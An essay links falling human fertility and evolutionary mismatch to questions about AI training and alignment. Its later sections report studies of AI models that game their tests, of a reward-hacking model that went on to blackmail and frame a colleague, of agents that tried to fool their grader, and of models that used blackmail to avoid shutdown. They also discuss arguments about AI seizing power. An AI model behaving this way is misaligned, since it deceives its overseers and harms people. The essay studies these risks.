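Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2024) defines it as the average number of children women would have if they lived through their fertile years and had children at a given year's birth rates. Without net migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) explains that two children replace two parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up mainly for children who die before they can have their own.

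The bank also lists United Nations estimates for the 20 largest economies. With the world figures from StatisticsTimes, they show how far rates have fallen:

| Place | Year | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1963 | 5.3 |
| World | 1990 | 3.3 |
| World | 2026 | 2.2 |
| Saudi Arabia, highest of the 20 | 2026 | 2.27 |
| Indonesia | 2026 | 2.08 |
| India | 2026 | 1.93 |
| Lowest of the 20 | 2026 | 0.76 |

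According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026), about 68% of people live in the 131 countries and areas, of the 237 the United Nations tracks, where fertility is below 2.1 births per woman. The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa. BioEdge (2026) describes a forecast in the Lancet in which 76% of countries fall below the replacement rate by 2050 and over 97% by 2100, while western and eastern sub-Saharan Africa keep comparatively high rates.

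Global fertility may already have fallen below the replacement rate. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the population to peak in 2056. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) gives the economists' peak as 9 billion and adds that fertility is trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the two economists are cautious about when fertility fell below replacement, because estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child and the data may be less accurate than that.

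The population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because many young people have yet to become parents. After that, decline could be quick by evolutionary standards. If the world's fertility rate settled at 1.6 children per woman, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before, and 9 billion people would become about 1 billion in eight generations. Even then, humans would greatly outnumber every other ape, so they would still be a success by Cannell's test.

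*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* dates the start of the fertility decline in most European countries to the second half of the nineteenth century, long before the contraceptive pill. Contraception helps people have sex without having children, but it can't fully explain the decline. Fertility fell while living standards were rising, which is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because animals usually breed more when they have more food.

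### Do small families pay off later?

Low fertility could still serve fitness if the children of small families did so well that they left more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, using Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

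Children from small families did better in school, were more likely to go to university and later had higher incomes. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. The advantage was largest in families already well off, and much of it lasted, though weaker, for two more generations.

It did not turn into more descendants. To estimate each person's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues added up

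relatedness × expected number of future children

over all the person's living descendants. A granddaughter who could expect 1.8 more children, for instance, would add 0.25 × 1.8, or 0.45. If small families paid off in the long run, fitness should have peaked at some moderate number of children. It rose in an almost straight line instead, even among people with the largest families. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

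This study is the best evidence that average behaviour in a rich country falls well short of maximising fitness, but it covers only one generation in part of one country with an unusually strong welfare state, and it has no genetic data. It also counts only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness would give an aunt some credit for helping to raise her nephews. But aunts would have to help a great deal to close a gap of that size.

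### Why people have fewer children

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews twelve evolutionary hypotheses for the decline. Under some of them, low fertility increases fitness in the long run, but Colleran finds no evidence that small families eventually have more descendants. In the three remaining kinds of explanation, low fertility reduces fitness.

One explanation for falling fertility is that old innate rewards now operate in a new environment. Selection favored a desire for sex and status, but not necessarily for a particular number of children, because sex reliably led to babies. Two centuries is too short a time for selection to adapt people to the new environment. The decline in Europe before modern contraceptives is hard to explain this way, although people had older methods. Colleran also notes that researchers have done almost no theoretical work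 on this explanation, despite its popularity.

Another explanation is that small families spread as a norm. People copy those they admire, and people who pursue prestigious careers often have children late or not at all, so those who copy the career may copy the small family too. People who move away from relatives also hear less from the grandmothers and aunts who would urge them to have children. This explanation fits the spread of low fertility across rich and poor countries and very different religions. But schools, wages and contraceptives spread to many of the same places, so the pattern alone doesn't show that imitation is the cause.

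The last explanation is that parents follow a strategy that used to work. For most of history, wealth and status helped children survive and marry, so it made sense to have fewer children and invest more in each. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on education, but nearly every child survives anyway. The strategy used to lead to more grandchildren, but now it leads to more education instead. The Swedish results match what this account predicts.

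Its claim about the past is less secure. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow three generations of pre-industrial Finns, and reports evidence that having more children reduced how well those children did. But *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* argues that in traditional economies children helped support themselves and relatives shared the work, so siblings competed less. In developing countries, the best evidence of such competition comes from more modern and urban places. If the trade-off was once mild, selection for a strong tendency in parents to limit their families would have been weaker.

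The three accounts make different predictions:

| Explanation | Future birth rates | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Old rewards, new environment | Low until a direct desire for children becomes more common, over many generations | Genes linked to wanting children become more common, and births then recover |
| Norms for small families | Follow whatever people come to admire, and could rise or fall within decades | Births change when role models change but the cost of raising a child does not |
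| A past strategy that misfires | Low while parents compete over education, higher if the competition eases | Parents whose children have a secure future go on to have more |

The speed of any recovery depends on whether children keep their parents' habits. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities that average four children each, and everyone else averages 1.6. Ignoring early deaths, the communities double every generation while the rest shrink by a fifth, and after five generations the two are about equal in size. If half the children leave each generation and adopt the majority's habits, the communities stop growing and make up less than 3% of the population after five generations. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is therefore right that the decline need not continue indefinitely, but we can't rely on selection to reverse it soon. Colleran describes models in which new lifestyles appear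 faster than selection can favour the people who resist them.

More than one account may be true, since Colleran suggests that different causes may have started the decline, spread it and kept fertility low. To separate them, researchers could compare communities in the same city that face the same wages, rents and school fees but admire different ways of life. If family sizes differ as much as the norms do, the cost of education can't be the main cause. A lottery that guaranteed some children a university place would test the idea that it is, because their parents would no longer need to save to help them compete for one. Detecting a growing inherited desire for children would take a study like the Swedish one with DNA samples, and probably another century of births.

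## What the human case shows about trained AI systems

Whether small families tell us anything about AI depends on which human process AI training resembles. Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the usual comparison, which matches natural selection with the training program and the brain with the trained system.

Natural selection changes only the genome, which specifies an organism that then learns, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and after each batch of examples the training program changes them slightly in a direction that should improve the model's score. Developers first score the model on how well it predicts human writing, then on how people or other programs rate its answers.

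### Pope's case for comparing training with a lifetime

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, argues that evolution influences a person's values only through the brain's learning process and its innate rewards. Someone who knew the learning process, the rewards, and everything the person had experienced would learn nothing more about the person's values from evolutionary history. Pope therefore compares AI training to how an individual brain forms values from rewards.

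Researchers also have much more evidence about individual learning than about human evolution. Humans evolved once, in conditions that researchers know only roughly, while billions of people have learned values from different experiences, and researchers can observe this learning and run experiments on it. In a 2022 essay, Pope guessed that about 60% of the evidence on how training produces values should come from human learning and about 4% from human evolution, with the rest from other fields, including AI itself. A later note to the essay moved much of the weight to research on AI systems.

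Pope also thinks evolution had almost no chance of producing people who care about inclusive fitness. Selection can only favour variants that exist, and before anyone had the concept of inclusive fitness, nobody could value it more than their neighbours did.

Pope explains the taste for ice cream without any failure of learning. A child eats ice cream, the child's brain produces a reward, and the child wants more. All of this learning happens in the modern environment, whereas the usual account treats the child as a system that trained on the savanna and then failed in a new setting. The case is closer to engineers training one copy of a system in one environment and a fresh copy in another, then finding that the two behave differently. For an AI system to acquire a bad habit the way a child acquires a taste for ice cream, its developers would have to reward that habit during training.

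Pope's argument is right about the child's brain, but developers do reward the wrong things by mistake. Engineers at Sony AI rewarded progress around the track and got an AI driver that wouldn't overtake. Pope's argument reclassifies the human taste for ice cream as an outer failure, meaning a flaw in the reward itself, and developers can still repeat that kind of failure.

Pope claims only that people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding, not that people pursue their own reward signal. This overlap would probably persist even if people became much more powerful. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to use new powers to rid the world of them.

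### The case for comparing evolution with AI research

One reply to Pope is that language models also learn on two timescales. A long training run determines how the model processes its input, and the model then adapts to each conversation without changing its weights. In this comparison, training corresponds to evolution and a conversation corresponds to a lifetime. The comparison is strained, because training also gives the model detailed information about the world, which a newborn doesn't have.

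A better reply compares evolution with AI research as a whole. Researchers try designs, training data and reward functions, and keep what works. In this comparison, each training run corresponds to one life, and both the outer and the inner gap remain.

Critics of this comparison point out that developers get feedback much sooner than natural selection does. If we measure a person's fitness by their number of grandchildren, the feedback takes about 50 years, 120 times as long as a five-month training run. Selection usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable new trait, and 10,000 years is 24,000 times as long as that run. Calendar time may exaggerate the difference, though, because AI systems read and write much faster than people.

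In a thought experiment, Byrnes puts an intelligent designer in evolution's place. The designer, called Ev, works on the savanna 100,000 years ago and wants humans to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate rewards for eating when hungry, avoiding injury and exploring their surroundings. Ev tests the design, makes some adjustments, and then leaves humans alone for 100,000 years.

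By the end of that time, people explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. Some avoid walking under ladders, and others dislike the hunger that Ev carefully designed and take Ozempic to weaken it. Ev could explain all of this in hindsight but would have had great difficulty predicting it.

The story answers the objection that evolution went wrong only because it was blind. Its weak point is the 100,000 years, because a designer who checked every month could have noticed the first surprises and changed the rewards. Byrnes expects that AI systems will eventually act on their own and invent new technology without detailed human approval. The comparison is much closer for such systems than for ones whose developers keep correcting them.

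| | Natural selection | Learning in one life | Training one AI system | AI research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes, which specify a learner | Connections in one brain | Weights of the finished network | Designs, training data and reward functions |
| How often | Every generation | Continually | After every batch of examples | Every few months |
| Feedback | Surviving descendants | Innate rewards, prediction errors and other people's reactions | Prediction errors, then ratings and test results | Test results, sales and complaints |
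| Chance to inspect and retry | None, because there is no designer | Parents see behaviour but can't restart a child | Developers can copy, test and restart the system, but only partly understand its weights | Developers can change the next system if they notice what went wrong |

No human process matches AI training in every row. Learning within one lifetime most closely matches how a reward turns into a goal. But parents don't choose their child's innate rewards, so we can learn little from one lifetime about whether designers can choose rewards well. Ev's story is more useful for that question.

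### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers can now study the question directly in AI systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. One of these was the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper compares such agents to humans, who pursue stand-ins for fitness.

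In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. A different agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This preference is hard to call a mistake, since nothing in the agent's training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

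The experiment closest to the human case used keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. The test then had twice as many keys as chests. Like a person who has come to want money for its own sake, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay reduced its return.

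More varied training often helped. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and relied on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large part of the maze. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and went back for the coin while a standard agent got stuck.

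Natural selection had no equivalent of that 2%, because contraceptives and supermarkets didn't exist on the savanna. Developers can add unusual situations to training, but only those they think of in time.

### Models that learned to cheat

Those agents were small and played simple games. Much recent work on language models concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They also gave the model hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Where it learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

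They then gave the model tasks unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misbehaviour. In another, it worked for a trading firm and could frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Behaviour worsened across these and other tests only in models that had learned to cheat. This agrees with a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Jose and Stastny describe it, cheating on coding tasks led models to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

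Changing the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat but behaved about as well on the other tasks as models that had never learned to. This remedy may not work for every model, since another group found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

What a model learns from a reward therefore depends on more than the rewarded action. The same may be true of people. Learning to bluff at poker doesn't usually make someone dishonest at work, but learning to deceive customers might.

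Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. On a combined measure of misconduct, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated opinions were therefore a poor guide to how further training would change it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link the model had already made between cheating and bad behaviour.

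The tests used invented scenarios, and other AI models judged the results. The tests show that bad conduct can spread from one kind of task to others, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that it might happen because a model that repeatedly exploits particular flaws learns a more general habit of pursuing whatever its evaluator will reward.

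METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, reports that many of the agents tried to understand or fool the system that graded them, while others showed restraint. The agents that focused on the grader may have wanted reward, which Turner thinks trained agents usually don't want, or they may have wanted to pass the test for some other reason.

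### Selection among copies of an agent

Evolution becomes a closer comparison when companies run many copies of an agent and keep those that do well. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process. Each copy must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards copies that complete the task, and in the other 20% it rewards copies that follow the rule. Rewarded copies reproduce and the rest disappear.

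A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But all the copies face the same conditions in each generation, so if they all choose the task, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Suppose each rewarded copy leaves two copies, and ten generations include eight that reward the task and two that reward the rule:

| Share of copies choosing the task | Growth when the task pays | Growth when the rule pays | Size after ten generations, starting from 1 |
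|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 90% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 80% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | × 1 | × 1 | 1 |

The lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies choosing the task matches how often the environment rewards it. If p is that frequency, f is the share of copies choosing the task and m is the number of copies that each rewarded copy leaves, the average growth rate is

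log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. A copy in the mixed lineage succeeds only 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The mixture works like a varied investment portfolio, giving up some of the average gain to avoid total loss.

The result depends on the copies facing the same conditions. If each copy faced its own conditions, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. If all the copies faced the same conditions in half of the generations, the best share would be 88%.

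Brennan and colleagues also ask what happens when the agent learns from experience. In a given situation, their learner chooses the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k is the number of times the task paid. Suppose humans never reward breaking a certain rule. After 100 encounters the learner breaks it with probability 1/102, or about 1%. Developers then move it to a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. After another 100 encounters, the probability of breaking the rule has risen to one half.

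The first violation comes much sooner than the even split, which takes 100 encounters. An observer who checks one random copy at each encounter will probably see a violation within 12. With ten times as much good experience, the even split takes 1,000 encounters, but the observer will probably still see a violation within 37. A learner that forgets faster, moving a tenth of the way towards each new result, reaches an even split within 7 encounters, no matter how long its earlier training lasted.

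Small neural networks showed the same contrast. A network that kept practising on its old examples broke the rules 12% of the time after about 21 encounters per situation in the test environment. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters.

But networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, moved towards always taking whichever action was rewarded more often instead of learning the mixture. So the 80/20 result applies to selection among lineages, and we shouldn't expect it from ordinary reward training. Brennan and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on a language model.

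An agent can also match what people reward without behaving well. If people reward breaking a rule a fifth of the time, a fifth of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage break it. The model also assumes that agents can't deceive whatever evaluates them, but many of the agents in METR's investigation were trying to do so.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

The argument from evolution assumes that strange motives in a powerful AI system would be disastrous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may be strange but disputes that this has to lead to disaster.

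Carlsmith doubts that AI motives will be as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on from human writing. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but training can at least build on that understanding, whereas natural selection had no such understanding to build on. Carlsmith also complains that people who treat an AI system's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard often don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

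The main argument doesn't depend on any of this. Carlsmith grants that an AI system powerful enough to bring about the long-term future it wants would need almost exactly the right goals, because pursuing slightly wrong ones to the limit could remove nearly everything people value. But developers can aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power. These refusals concern what the system does now, not the future it wants. For example, such a system won't tell one lie today even to avoid telling five tomorrow.

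The reasons behind such refusals don't have to resemble human ones. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make and are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI system would need to behave safely in the situations it encounters, which is a lower standard than sharing human values in every possible situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many strange motives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and that more power would always serve this motive. Carlsmith replies that a system can have some reason to seize power without deciding to try. It may dislike the means or fear failure, and developers can limit its opportunities. Carlsmith's reply is persuasive for systems of moderate ability, but less so for one that could take over easily and in many ways.

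Companies will also want AI systems that pursue long-term results. A system told to make as much money as possible without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful plans that its prohibitions don't quite cover. It may also behave well only while it believes people are testing it. Carlsmith acknowledges these problems and adds that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations. It seems "extremely dangerous" to Carlsmith to rely on systems smarter than humans to refuse power for alien reasons.

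Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more optimistic. Living things have to keep repairing and feeding themselves or they die, so selection gave them values that serve survival. An AI system does nothing to maintain itself, and if its electricity failed, it would stop. Heylighen concludes that AI acquires preferences from people but has no inherent values, and that we need not worry about it wanting to dominate or exterminate us. *The Selfish Machine* reports a similar argument from other optimists, that systems not produced by natural selection need not have a drive for dominance.

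The difference in origin is real, but it doesn't tell us how AI systems will behave. Brennan and colleagues mention experiments in which models used blackmail when their continued operation was under threat. Heylighen could say that the models learned this from human writing, or that staying in operation helped them finish a task. Either way, the preference for staying in operation would be acquired, but the victim would still face blackmail. Acquired preferences can be strong in people too, as the Russian dissenters showed.

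Heylighen also argues that AI systems become submissive because developers and users select them for usefulness. In this view, the greater danger is that they flatter people and confirm their delusions. That danger is already serious, but people who try to select for usefulness may select for something else. A test that checks only whether the task is complete will also favour agents that complete it by breaking the rules.

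### Which conclusions depend on the human case

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets out the simple argument that AI systems won't want to maximise their training score because humans don't want to maximise fitness. That argument relies on evidence from a single species. But we no longer need the human example to show that an agent can train on a correct reward and still pursue something else, because the mouse and the key collector are enough. Nor do we need it to show that rewarded cheating can spread to other tasks, or that later training can undo earlier lessons.

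Developers can also test directly whether a model resists being switched off, rather than rely on Heylighen's comparison with living things. The result matters regardless of whether the model's preferences are inherent or acquired. Carlsmith's main argument doesn't depend on the human case either, since it is about which motives would be safe, wherever they came from.

The human case matters more for predictions about systems that could remake their surroundings without human help. Humans are the only species that has done anything similar, and their learned desires took them far from what selection favoured. Soares's claim that abilities generalise further than aims therefore relies heavily on human history. Some people go further and predict a sudden jump in AI abilities, because human civilisation grew so quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides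 no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One reason for doubt is that genes don't pass on what parents have learned, so human knowledge could build up only once people had culture. An AI training run keeps adding to the same network, so it doesn't have the same bottleneck.

Pope's more hopeful prediction also depends on evidence from humans. We expect the dog lover to go on loving dogs because ordinary people usually still love the same things after a promotion or an inheritance. But no one has ever had the power to remake the world alone, and even dictators need other people to carry out their orders.
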